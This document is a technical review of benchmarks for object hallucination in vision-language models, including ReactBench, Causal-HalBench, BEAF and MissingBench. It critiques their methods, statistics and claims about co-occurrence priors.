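*Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a test called ROPE (Recognition-based Object Probing Evaluation). The researchers drew red boxes around five objects in a photograph and asked models to name all five, choosing each name from a list of 50. The objects are all of the same kind in the uniform sets (AAAAA), such as five apples, and all different in the mixed sets (ABCDE). In a third kind of set, only the last object differs (AAAAB). The researchers also asked about each box in a separate prompt.

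The table gives the share of wrong names on images from outside the source collections' training sets.

| Model | Uniform, all at once | Mixed, all at once | Uniform, one at a time | Mixed, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.7% | 45.5% | 20.2% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4V | 36.9% | 65.8% | 35.1% | 64.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 20.6% | 82.3% | 22.1% | 69.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 36.9% | 91.6% | 28.1% | 76.6% |

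GPT-4o's error rate was about 26 points higher on mixed sets than on uniform ones, whether it named the objects together or separately, so its own earlier answers can't explain the gap. Differences between the images might explain it. COCO supplied 59% of the uniform images and 31% of the mixed ones, and the rest came from ADE20K. Five copies of an object also help a model, because a half-hidden apple is easier to name when four others are in plain view.

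Earlier answers did affect later ones in the LLaVA models. In the AAAAB sets, Chen and colleagues supplied the correct names of the first four objects and let LLaVA name the fifth. It was almost never right, and nearly all its wrong answers were A. LLaVA named the odd object correctly 23% of the time when asked about it alone and 19% when it came first in the list. Words already written can steer what comes next, as they do in captions, but here they led the model to repeat A rather than name something associated with it. Object A is in the picture, so this error isn't object hallucination.

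The mixed sets provide a rough test of whether naming some objects leads a model to guess others that usually appear with them. LLaVA-1.6-34B named 18% of the objects correctly when it was given the correct names of the earlier ones, compared with 31% when it was asked about each object separately. If the earlier names strongly suggested the next object, they should have improved accuracy, because objects that usually go together often do appear together. The longer prompt may have confused the model enough to hide a small benefit.

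One example in the paper looks like association. When GPT-4V had to name several objects, it called a whisk beside a knife a "fork", although it could locate the whisk when the question mentioned it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the knife led the model to answer "fork". But the model may also have confused the two because a whisk looks a little like a fork, and a question containing the word "whisk" gives the answer away. Across the test, they found that wrong names tended to be common COCO classes and to appear early in the list of options. They did not measure which classes appeared together.

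### What two scenes have in common

Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *What's in Common?*, created new images for their test, Common-O, because models may have seen photographs from the web in training. They placed up to seven household objects arbitrarily on a blanket, counter or floor and photographed them from several angles. Then they changed the background and rearranged the objects. They made the other 55% of the examples with a game engine, which put objects at random into 16 positions. Each of the 10,586 questions shows two scenes and asks which objects from a list appear in both. A single wrong or missing object makes the whole answer wrong.

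GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout scored highest, at 35%. On a second version, with 8 to 16 objects in each computer-generated scene, no model scored above about 1%.

The 35% sounds worse than it is. In the examples that the paper prints, the list has seven objects. If a model judges each one independently and is right with probability *q*, then

$$q^7 = 0.35 \quad \Rightarrow \quad q \approx 0.86$$

An accuracy of 86% per object is therefore enough for a score of 35%. GPT-4o correctly answered 77% of yes-or-no questions about single objects in one picture, which by the same formula would give only 16%. Its low score is therefore not evidence that comparing scenes is harder for it than recognising objects. Comparing scenes was clearly harder for PerceptionLM-8B, which scored 2% when its 85% accuracy on single pictures would predict about 31%. (Its training had not included several images at once,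 so the researchers joined the two pictures into one.) The longer list of objects doesn't fully explain the models' low scores on the complex version either, because 86% accuracy on each of 16 objects would still give 9%.

At least one wrongly chosen object appeared in 53% of the answers. Ross and colleagues count every such object as a hallucination, but some may be visible in one of the two pictures. A model that picks a marker visible only in the left picture has lost track of which picture it was in rather than invented it.

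Models did worse when similar objects were present. Ross and colleagues describe this as more hallucination and suggest that models may be relying on which objects appeared together in training. To measure similarity, they took the names of the objects that the two scenes shared, converted them into lists of numbers with a text model, and used the highest similarity between any two. Across the 12 models in their table, the correlation between this measure and accuracy ranged from −0.10 to −0.41, so similarity accounts for at most about 17% of the variation in accuracy.

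Accuracy is a poor measure of hallucination here. In 13 of the 20 randomly sampled mistakes the paper prints, the model only left out shared objects or answered that there were none, and chose no wrong object. The number of shared objects could also explain some of the correlation, even if similarity had no effect. More shared objects make more pairs (two make one pair, six make 15), so the highest similarity tends to rise, and they also give the model more to leave out.

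If similarity does have an effect, the simpler explanation is that similar things are easy to confuse. The lists include a silver and a gold jigger (a small measure for spirits), pill bottles in two colours and pots in three. A model that mixes up the pots will fail even without a prior about which objects usually appear together. The arbitrary layouts also provide fewer cues for such a co-occurrence prior than a real kitchen would, although some of the hand-picked sets consist entirely of kitchen or bar tools. Ross and colleagues never counted which objects appear together in training data, so the co-occurrence explanation is a guess, and the less likely of the two.

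Visual similarity and frequent co-occurrence would predict different errors for pairs of objects that have only one of these properties. An orange and a basketball look somewhat alike but rarely appear together, while a keyboard and a mouse often appear together but look very different.

### The same pictures together and one at a time

*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a later test, MIOH, which makes a comparison that Common-O lacks. The researchers asked 29 models about sets of pictures, for instance whether any picture in a set contains a zebra. MIOH includes plausible absent objects, chosen either by P(A | B) in COCO (the share of pictures containing object B that also contain object A) or by how well CLIP matches the object's name to the picture. The paper reports one score for both kinds, so it doesn't separate the effect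 of expectation from that of resemblance. One question is about a keyboard, and its pictures show office-like rooms and game consoles.

On questions about whether objects were present, the models averaged 62.4% on easy sets, 51.9% when the absent objects were plausible and 30.0% when the number of pictures rose to eight. GPT-5 scored 91.4% on the easy sets. Its score fell by about 3 points, to 88.6%, with plausible absent objects and by about 36 points, to 55.3%, with eight pictures.

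Part of that loss occurs because errors accumulate across pictures. If a model wrongly reports a zebra in 5% of single pictures, it will report one somewhere in a set of eight 34% of the time, because 1 − 0.95⁸ is 0.34. Min and colleagues controlled for this by also asking about each picture separately and combining the answers, which lets errors accumulate in the same way. Every model they compared did better with separate pictures, so showing the pictures together causes additional errors.

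Those errors can occur without expectation. *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's internal representations of different pictures become more alike when it processes them together, so details of one picture may leak into another. After a picture of a bat, leakage would make a model report a bat on the empty field in the next picture, while a co-occurrence prior would make it report a ball. A researcher could check for this difference by asking about both objects and then replacing the bat picture with one of a toaster, which none of these tests does.

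### A clip from another video

*NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether video models sacrifice accuracy for a coherent story. The researchers took 1,000 videos with written descriptions of each event and inserted a clip from a different video into each. They used CLIP to rank the candidate clips by similarity to the original, and chose the most similar, the median and the least similar. They put each at the start, middle or end, which gave nine versions of every video. In one example, a model describing a vacuum cleaner advertisement left out a shot of a noise meter.

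The models described the edited videos, and GPT-4o compared the descriptions with the lists of events. "Invented" events include real events that a model described wrongly.

| Model | Described events that were invented | Original events left out | Inserted events left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 13.6% | 26.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.7% | 39.3% | 34.4% |
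| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 27.8% | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| Video-LLaVA | 52.4% | 78.2% | 85.9% |

Most of what the models invent has little to do with the inserted clip. In a controlled comparison, Lee and colleagues gave three models eight frames of the original video, then the same eight plus one frame from the clip. The invented share rose from 48.3% to 52.3% for Video-LLaVA, from 46.3% to 47.9% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 24.9% to 26.6% for LLaVA-OneVision. Even these small rises need not come from a pull toward a coherent story, because a model may misdescribe an action it sees in only one frame. Omissions of original events rose for Video-LLaVA and fell for the other two.

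All three models left out the inserted event more often in the edited video than when they saw the clip alone. Video-LLaVA's omission rate rose from 80.8% to 90.7%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the models' preference for a coherent story, but the number of frames may also explain it, since the models saw eight frames of the clip when it was alone and only one when it was inserted. Giving mPLUG-Owl3 64 frames of the edited videos instead of 8 reduced its omissions of inserted events from 57.2% to 33.6% and its invented share from 36.7% to 21.5%.

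LLaVA-OneVision left out inserted clips more often when they closely resembled the rest of the video, and it also invented more events in those cases. This too fits the story explanation badly, because a model building a coherent story should drop the clip that doesn't belong, like the noise meter. Merging two similar scenes into one would produce the pattern. Position mattered more for Video-LLaVA. Clips inserted at the end led to the most invented events and the most omissions of original events, while the model tended to skip clips inserted at the start or in the middle.

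NOAH's yes-or-no questions are better evidence of expectation. One set asks about events taken at random from other videos, and another asks about absent events that people wrote to fit the story. A model gets credit only if it also correctly answers a matching question about a real event, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Random absent events | Plausible absent events |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.0% | 53.6% |
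| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93.7% | 79.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 78.1% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 66.8% |

As with POPE's random and plausible objects, a general habit of saying "yes" can't explain the large fall for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. However, the real events also differ between the two sets. Questions in the first set are about the inserted clip, while those in the second are about events from anywhere in the video, which may be harder to spot. A plausible event also tends to share its people and setting with something the video does show, so a model could mistake one for the other. Asking models the same questions about the unedited videos would show whether the expectation came from the inserted clip or was already created by the original video.

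## How ReactBench erases an expected object from a photograph

Researchers can erase the ball from a photograph of a game to test whether a model still reports it. The bat, the players and the wording of the question stay the same. For the Relational Erasure task of ReactBench (May 2026), Zhou and colleagues chose pairs of objects that often appear together and erased one of the two. The task has 19,140 questions and 1,595 edited photographs, including the one of the boy's empty baseball glove.

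### Choosing what to erase

The pairs come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people labelled objects and their relations, such as "mustard on hot dog". With *C* for the number of photographs, Zhou and colleagues kept a pair of objects *A* and *B* if

$$C(A \cap B) \ge 50 \quad \text{and} \quad \max\bigl(P(B \mid A),\ P(A \mid B)\bigr) \ge 0.2$$

The two objects must appear together at least 50 times, and at least one must predict the other with a probability of 0.2 or more.

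Suppose 400 photographs show a hot dog, 150 show mustard and 60 show both (these counts are invented). The pair meets the first condition. P(hot dog | mustard) is 60/150, or 0.40, and P(mustard | hot dog) is 60/400, or 0.15. The larger probability is above 0.2, so the pair stays.

But the edit removes the mustard and leaves the hot dog, so the smaller figure matters: a model that had learned these frequencies exactly would give mustard a probability of only 15% in a hot dog picture. The rule also favours common objects, as POPE's does. If people appear in 30% of all photographs and in 25% of those with hot dogs, the pair "person" and "hot dog" would pass, although a person is slightly less likely when there is a hot dog.

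A multimodal model then looked at each photograph, chose which object to erase and wrote an instruction for an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. The sample instruction for a photograph of a boy on a skateboard is to remove the four wheels and keep the deck and axle trucks. Human checkers compared the edited pictures with the originals and accepted about 40% of the edits across the three ReactBench tasks that use editing. The paper's first author later reviewed every question and removed fewer than 5% of the accepted pictures.

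### Twelve questions about one missing object

In one picture, the editor has erased a line of mustard from a hot dog. Each picture has 12 questions, which combine three formats with four styles. The table gives the tested models' average accuracy for each style.

| Style | What it asks about the mustard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense hint | Notes that hot dogs often have mustard, then asks about this one | 69.3% |
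| Direct | Whether there is a line of mustard | 57.8% |
| Premise | What texture the mustard has | 55.6% |
| Absurd alternative | Whether there is mustard or a bicycle on the bun | 31.6% |

The models correctly answered 61.5% of the yes-or-no questions, 50.4% of the multiple-choice questions and 22.1% of the short-answer questions.

These two sets of averages are inconsistent. Each style and each format covers an equal share of the same 12 questions, so both sets should have the same overall average, but the formats average 44.7% and the styles 53.6%. The paper's error rates for individual questions give the same best and worst styles, but with accuracies of about 55% for commonsense hints and about a third for absurd alternatives.

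Zhou and colleagues designed the commonsense hints to mislead models, but suggest that the hints made the models more alert instead. The wording alone may explain this, because mentioning what hot dogs usually have and then asking about this one implies that it could be an exception. The absurd questions, by contrast, encourage wrong answers. The right answer is "neither", but a model that chooses between the two options given will pick mustard over a bicycle even without a strong expectation of mustard.

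The premise questions show how much the format matters. When Qwen3.5-27B had to write its own answer to a question like the one about texture, it was wrong for 92.0% of the pictures. When it could choose from a list that included a denial, such as "There is no yellow mustard squeeze line", it was wrong for 18.5%. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct went from 61.6% to 13.6%. The pictures and the missing objects were the same, so many of the wrong written answers probably came from going along with the question. (The list may also make the task too easy, because the option that denies the object is always correct.)

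Khayatan and colleagues found a similar effect in unedited photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly denied 54.6% of plausible absent objects when asked plainly about them, but rejected only 6.3% of questions that assumed those objects were present. Even for ReactBench's plain yes-or-no question, the answers depended on the wording. Qwen3-VL-4B was wrong 16.0% of the time on one of the question's two versions and 95.2% of the time on the other.

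### Accuracy by model

The table gives accuracy on all the erasure questions, with and without an instruction to reason in writing first. Zhou and colleagues ran two of the models only with reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 64.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | – | 60.7% |
| MiMO-VL-7B | – | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 50.1% | 50.3% |
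| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 47.4% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 42.1% | 43.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 29.3% | 43.8% |

The table leaves out four models because their detailed results look unreliable. If you multiply Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate on each question by 0.838, you get the rate printed for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to within about 0.1 points in all but one column. The same is true of InternVL3-8B and InternVL2.5-26B with a factor of about 1.07. Separate runs of two different models would not match like this, so some of these rates are probably not separate measurements.

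Newer models did not always do better. Qwen3.5-27B, from 2026, scored 16 points below Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, from 2025. Some of the difference may come from how readily each model contradicts a question, since their error rates were much closer when the premise questions came with a list of answers than when they didn't.

Every ReactBench question is about an erased object, so a model that always said the object was absent would score very well. Zhou and colleagues report no scores for the unedited photographs or for erased objects that nobody would expect in the scene. ReactBench therefore can't show how much of the error rate depends on the pairs being common.

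Chain of thought improved four of the seven models that have both scores in the table and made three worse. LLaVA-1.6-7B gained 14.5 points, improving on every question and most of all on those that called for a written answer to a false premise or an absurd alternative. On premise questions, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct's error rate fell from 61.6% to 46.8% for written answers but rose from 13.6% to 32.4% for multiple choice. Reasoning did more harm in *PVFH-Bench*, whose questions presuppose a look-alike of something in the picture. It lowered the accuracy of all five models tested with and without it, including Qwen3.5-Plus, which fell from 74.8% to 36.8%.

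### Part, activity or scene

Zhou and colleagues also sorted the errors models made when using chain of thought. They attributed 26.9% to completing a visible whole with its missing part, 33.2% to the activity and 34.8% to the scene. The remaining 5.1% fitted none of these categories.

They told the labelling model, a language model, that any visual evidence in the written reasoning was made up because of co-occurrence priors, and asked it which type of prior had caused the error. It could answer that none of the three types applied, but it had no label for errors caused by a misread shadow or a leading question. The split is therefore based on the assumption that co-occurrence priors caused the errors, so it can't be evidence that they did.

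The labels also vary too much between models to reflect what was erased. For LLaVA-OV-7B, 6% of the errors were attributed to missing parts and 61% to the scene, compared with 44% and 22% for Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking. Both models answered the same questions, and whether an erased object is part of another, as a handle is part of a wok, doesn't depend on the model.

Qwen3.5-9B made 4,253 errors labeled "part", so the test must include at least that many questions about missing parts. LLaVA-OV-7B made only 703. If the label depended on the missing object, LLaVA-OV-7B would have been wrong on at most 17% of the questions about parts, although it was wrong on 57% of all questions. More likely, the labels reflect how each model writes. A model that begins by describing the whole scene will seem to have inferred the object from the scene.

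The model's answer about the empty baseball glove also has more than one possible explanation. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the activity. But the question offered four descriptions of what was inside the glove, and three of them described baseballs. One of those baseballs had red stitching, like the ball in the model's answer. The model may have taken the ball from the list and then written reasoning to fit it.

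### The same question before and after the edit

Unlike ReactBench, two earlier tests compare a model's answers on the edited picture with its answers on the original photograph. For *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) made 1,727 edited pictures from 500 COCO photographs by erasing one kind of object at a time. They asked models, before and after each edit, whether the object was there. They also counted how often the edit changed a model's answers about other objects, which should have stayed the same.

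| Model | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Right both times | Changed answers about other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | 95.5% | 84.7% | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 96.4% | 72.2% | 24.3% | 6.4% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 96.7% | 72.1% | 24.6% | 7.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.9% | 61.4% | 32.6% | 5.6% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 84.8% | 51.9% | 33.5% | 5.2% |
| Shikra-7B | 83.9% | 31.6% | 52.7% | 5.7% |

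All six models said "yes" less often after the edit, so the picture had some influence. LLaVA-1.5-13B still reported 72% of the erased objects.

A general tendency to answer "yes" explains only part of that. BEAF also asks about objects that were never in the photographs, and its published precision and recall imply that LLaVA-1.5-13B reported about 30% of those. Shikra reported about 32% of the erased objects and 10% of the others. These estimates assume one question about the erased object for each edited picture. The erased objects had belonged in their scenes, so a co-occurrence prior would produce this difference, but traces of the edit could too.

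In a few cases, erasing one object changed Shikra's answer about another. In one scene, erasing either a vase or a book corrected most of Shikra's errors about other objects. This comes closer to showing that accompanying objects influence the model's answers, but Moon and colleagues show it only for selected examples.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, He, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, ROHE, with 5,504 pairs of original and edited COCO photographs. In one pair, they erased the ball from a tennis scene, and the model answered that there was a sports ball in both pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right about 99.8% of the original photographs, but it got both pictures right in only 39.2% of pairs. The best of the 13 models, Monkey-Chat, got both right in 68.2% of pairs, partly because it answered "no" more often, and it missed 14%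 of the objects in the originals.

Sports equipment was among the harder categories. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 25.5% of those pairs right, compared with 74.6% for animals. A ball is strongly expected in a tennis match, but it is also small, so the model may have been unable to tell whether it was there. Sharper input helped, as SPHINX got 37.6% of all pairs right and a version that takes larger images got 53.7%. He and colleagues suggest another cause: training teaches models much more about what is in a picture than about what is missing.

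### Traces of the edit

An edited picture may still contain evidence of the erased object. Moon and colleagues give the example of a leftover tail, from which a person or a model could infer a cat. They had people repair such pictures by hand, and He and colleagues discarded pairs with visible traces. In ReactBench's skateboard example, "a slight shadow" is one of the accepted answers to what is beneath the board. A model could mistake a shadow there for wheels even if it didn't particularly expect them.

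Traces could also make the test easier. A smudge on an otherwise sharp picture may reveal that something is missing, and a model trained on many edited images might then answer "no". We don't know which effect is larger.

The editor fills the hole with whatever its training makes likely, so the edit itself could affect what models report. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which erases objects to see how much they matter to descriptions of a scene, raises this problem and repeats its experiment with a second editor of a different type. The gap between people and models remained. ReactBench used only one editor. Another useful check would be to erase an unexpected object of the same size, such as a toaster lying on a baseball field. If models reported the missing toaster as often as the missing ball, the edit would be a more likely cause than the surroundings. Replacing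 a neighbouring object instead, as Causal-HalBench does, tests the effect of the surroundings more directly.

### Missing parts and stronger models

ReactBench tested only open models. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five closed and five open models on 118 hand-picked photographs. The researchers had erased an essential part from each photograph, such as an aeroplane's horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail), using the image editor Nano Banana 2 for most and a manual eraser for the rest. People checked the edited images. The models had to say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

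The second column gives the share of unedited photographs in which the model reported the part. The next three give its answers after the edit, when "not visible" was the correct answer. For the last column, the researchers told the model after its first answer that an object detector had not found the part, then asked again.

| Model | Part reported, unedited | "Not visible" | "Hard to see" | "Clearly visible" | "Not visible" after detector result |
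|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 75.4% | 1.7% | 22.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 70.3% | 2.5% | 27.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 24.6% | 66.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8% | 58.5% | 9.3% | 32.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 57.6% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 64.4% |
| GLM 4.6V | 94.1% | 52.5% | 0.8% | 46.6% | 56.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9% | 49.2% | 24.6% | 26.3% | 52.5% |
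| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1% | 48.3% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 73.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 47.5% | 0.8% | 51.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% | 39.8% | 16.1% | 48.3% |

All ten models reported the part in more than 93% of the unedited photographs, so they could usually recognise it. After the edit, even Gemini 3.1 Pro still reported it in about a quarter of the photographs. With only 118 photographs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so most of the ranking is uncertain.

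Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest score, but it claimed least often that the missing part was clearly visible. Most of its wrong answers were "hard to see", as one would expect from a model that couldn't find the part and assumed it must be there. Qwen 3.5 Flash, by contrast, usually reported a clear view of the missing part.

The detector result was simulated and always correct. It helped Qwen 3.5 Plus and Kimi K2.5 considerably and most of the others only a little. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign of how firmly the models hold to their expectations. But real detectors miss a lot. One that the researchers tested, OWLv2, found the part in only 47.4% of the unedited photographs at its standard setting, and correctly found nothing in 83.8% of the edited ones. The strength of the evidence from a failed detection is then

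$$\frac{P(\text{not detected} \mid \text{absent})}{P(\text{not detected} \mid \text{present})} = \frac{0.838}{1 - 0.474} \approx 1.6$$

By Bayes' rule, odds of 1.6 to 1 should barely change the mind of someone who is confident that aeroplanes have stabilisers. So giving the detector little weight may have been reasonable.

Guo and colleagues let three models crop the picture and adjust its brightness and contrast, but the models scored about the same as they did without these tools. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.2% of the time, Qwen 3.5 Flash 51.7% and Qwen 3.5 Plus 48.3%. One of them cropped to the tail of the aeroplane, and the enlarged picture clearly showed that the stabiliser was missing, but the model concluded that it had cropped the stabiliser out. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2 either. It scored 65.3% with no reasoning and 57.6% at the highest setting, a difference small enough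 to be chance.

Almost every aeroplane has a stabiliser, so it is an extreme case of an expected object. Guo and colleagues argue that this makes missing parts harder for models than objects such as a toothbrush missing from a bathroom, since ordinary photographs often show bathrooms without one. They did not ask about absent parts that nobody would expect, so some of the errors may come from a general tendency to avoid answering "not visible".

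### Odd objects in plain view

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on a related problem in March 2026. It uses 300 pairs of generated images, each pairing an ordinary scene with an odd version of it, such as a chicken with two wings and one with six. The test shows whether newer models report the usual thing when a picture contradicts it. Nothing is missing from the odd pictures, so the errors are not object hallucination, a distinction Chen and colleagues also make.

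Each multiple-choice question offers the correct answer, the ordinary one and two others. The last column gives the share of the model's wrong answers about odd pictures that were the ordinary one. A model that picked its wrong answers at random would choose the ordinary one a third of the time.

| Model | Ordinary pictures, correct | Odd pictures, correct | Errors that chose the ordinary answer |
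|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 81.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 95.6% | 74.4% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.3% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 64.7% | 85.9% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 91.7% | 64.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 58.9% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.3% | 53.3% | 78.6% |

All eight models did worse on the odd pictures, and most of their errors leaned toward the ordinary answer. Errors in perception alone would be spread more evenly, although a model that can't reliably count six fingers might also default to five. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best here, as it did with missing parts.

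Reasoning helped more with odd objects than with absent ones. In CDH-Bench, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL beat the Instruct version on odd pictures at all four sizes, by 8 to 17 points across both question formats. ReactBench has a separate task with altered attributes, such as a flat, ribbon-like rope. Chain of thought raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct by 8.0 points on that task but lowered it by 5.6 points on erased objects. This may be because a model can describe a strange rope as it reasons, while an erased object leaves only the background to describe.

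## How Causal-HalBench changes the surroundings and repeats the question

If a bat leads a model to report a ball, taking the bat away should make the report less likely. ReactBench can't test this, because it erases the ball and leaves the bat. Causal-HalBench, which Xu and colleagues published in March 2026, instead changes the object that might prompt the false report. The researchers replaced one object in a photograph with an unlikely one, replacing a skier with a bear, for example, and asked the same questions about the rest of the picture before and after. Because the wording stays the same, a language prior can't explain a change in the answers. Neither can a general tendency to say "yes", unless the edit changes that tendency.

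### From a skier to a bear

The photographs come from COCO. In the paper's example, the labelled objects are a person, a backpack and skis, and the researchers want to replace the person. They pick one of the other labelled objects at random, weighted by how often each appears with people (59% for the backpack and 41% for the skis). Here they pick the skis. They then list the objects that appear least often with skis, and Google's Gemini chooses the one that would best fit in the person's place, a bear.

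Gemini also writes a description in which a bear with a backpack glides on skis along a snowy trail. An image editor follows this description to paint over the person. The researchers widened the painted area beyond the person's outline so that the outline would not determine what the editor drew. They discarded poor results by hand, which left 1,387 edited pictures made from 757 photographs.

For each edit, the questions cover the accompanying object that is still there (the skis), the object that was added (the bear) and two absent objects that often appear with the one that was replaced. For the skier, one of these absent objects is a snowboard. The snow and skis still in the picture suggest a snowboard at least as strongly as a person does. The edit removes only the person's contribution to that expectation, so a small change in the answers doesn't mean that the surroundings as a whole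 have a small effect.

### The causal diagram

Xu and colleagues explain the test with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The picture and the question each have an arrow to the answer. A third factor, co-occurrence, has arrows to both the picture and the answer. For example, skis and people often appear together, which affects what photographs contain and also affects the model's answers, because the model has learned the pattern. A common cause like this, called a confounder, can make a model's answers fit the pictures even when the model has not checked for the object.

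Setting the picture by hand cuts the arrow from co-occurrence to the picture. In the notation of causal analysis, do(X = *x*) means that an experimenter has fixed the picture X. The average effect of the edit is

$$\text{ACE} = E[Y \mid do(X = x_{\text{edited}}),\, Q] - E[Y \mid X,\, Q]$$

where *Q* is the question and *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each term is therefore just an accuracy.

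The diagram adds less than it appears to. After training, a model's learned associations are fixed, and its answer depends only on the picture and the question, apart from any randomness in choosing words. The edit therefore has no confounder to remove. Comparing the answers before and after the edit measures the effect of everything the edit changed, including any damage to the picture.

### Three measures

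The first measure is the accuracy lost on companions, the second is the accuracy gained on absent objects, and the third is the share of newcomers that the model misses:

$$\text{CAC} = \text{Acc}(X, Q_{\text{companion}}) - \text{Acc}(X_{\text{edited}}, Q_{\text{companion}})$$

$$\text{AAC} = \text{Acc}(X_{\text{edited}}, Q_{\text{absent}}) - \text{Acc}(X, Q_{\text{absent}})$$

$$\text{CHR} = 1 - \text{Acc}(X_{\text{edited}}, Q_{\text{newcomer}})$$

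A model that relied entirely on expectation would say that the picture of the skier contains skis (right) and a snowboard (wrong). It would say that the picture of the bear contains no skis (wrong), no snowboard (right) and no bear (wrong). Its CAC, AAC and CHR would each be 1 − 0 = 1. A model that checked the pictures for each object would score 0 on all three.

Causal-HalBench calls CHR a hallucination rate, but failing to report a bear that is in the image is an omission. Unlike the other two measures, CHR has no "before" value for comparison.

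### Results for nine models

| Model | Companions found, before → after | Loss (CAC) | Absent objects denied, before → after | Gain (AAC) | Newcomers missed (CHR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0% → 85.6% | 5.4 | 75.2% → 85.4% | 10.2 | 7.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 88.9% → 86.1% | 2.8 | 72.4% → 79.5% | 7.1 | 29.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 89.8% → 86.6% | 3.2 | 78.1% → 80.9% | 2.8 | 14.9% |
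| GPT-4o | 79.1% → 75.5% | 3.6 | 91.0% → 92.5% | 1.5 | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 90.9% → 86.4% | 4.5 | 81.1% → 82.2% | 1.1 | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% → 68.2% | 1.8 | 97.6% → 98.1% | 0.5 | 27.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9% → 73.8% | 8.1 | 87.4% → 87.7% | 0.3 | 21.4% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 81.8% → 77.9% | 3.8 | 93.7% → 94.0% | 0.3 | 14.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.8% → 79.2% | 3.6 | 94.8% → 95.0% | 0.2 | 14.4% |

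(The paper also prints an overall accuracy, but for several models it doesn't match these figures. GPT-4o's parts give about 87%, and the printed total is 84.3%.)

All nine models changed in the direction that a co-occurrence prior predicts, on both companions and absent objects. Only Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5 improved much on absent objects, but some of the others had little room to improve because they made few such errors to begin with. Kimi-VL's false reports fell by 41%, GPT-4o's by 17% and MiniCPM-o's by 13%. GPT-4o improved by fewer percentage points than MiniCPM-o but eliminated a larger share of its errors.

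The figures for newcomers need a baseline, such as how often the models found ordinary companions in the untouched photographs. Six of the nine models found the out-of-place newcomers more often than those companions. InternVL2.5 is the clearest exception. It missed 29.3% of newcomers but only 11.1% of companions, although it had the best POPE score of the seven open models.

Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to co-occurrence, citing Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT. The evidence is weak. Qwen2.5-VL changed less than LLaVA-NeXT on both before-and-after measures. It did miss more newcomers, but it also missed 30% of the companions in unedited photographs, so it is probably just more likely to answer "no".

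### How much could be chance

The test has 2,774 questions about absent objects in each condition. At an accuracy of 90%, each score has a standard error of 0.57 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between two independent scores, which here is

$$\sqrt{0.57^2 + 0.57^2} \approx 0.8 \text{ points}$$

Chance would often produce differences of up to about 1.6 points, and six of the nine gains are smaller than that.

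But the scores are not independent, because the models answered the same questions before and after. A question that is hard with the skier is usually hard with the bear too, and only the answers that change affect the difference. If a share *b* of the answers goes from wrong to right and a share *c* from right to wrong, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

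Moon and colleagues found that erasing an object changed between 5% and 7% of answers about other objects. Suppose that 6.5% of GPT-4o's answers changed here, 4% for the better and 2.5% for the worse. The gain of 1.5 points would then be about three times its standard error of 0.48 points.

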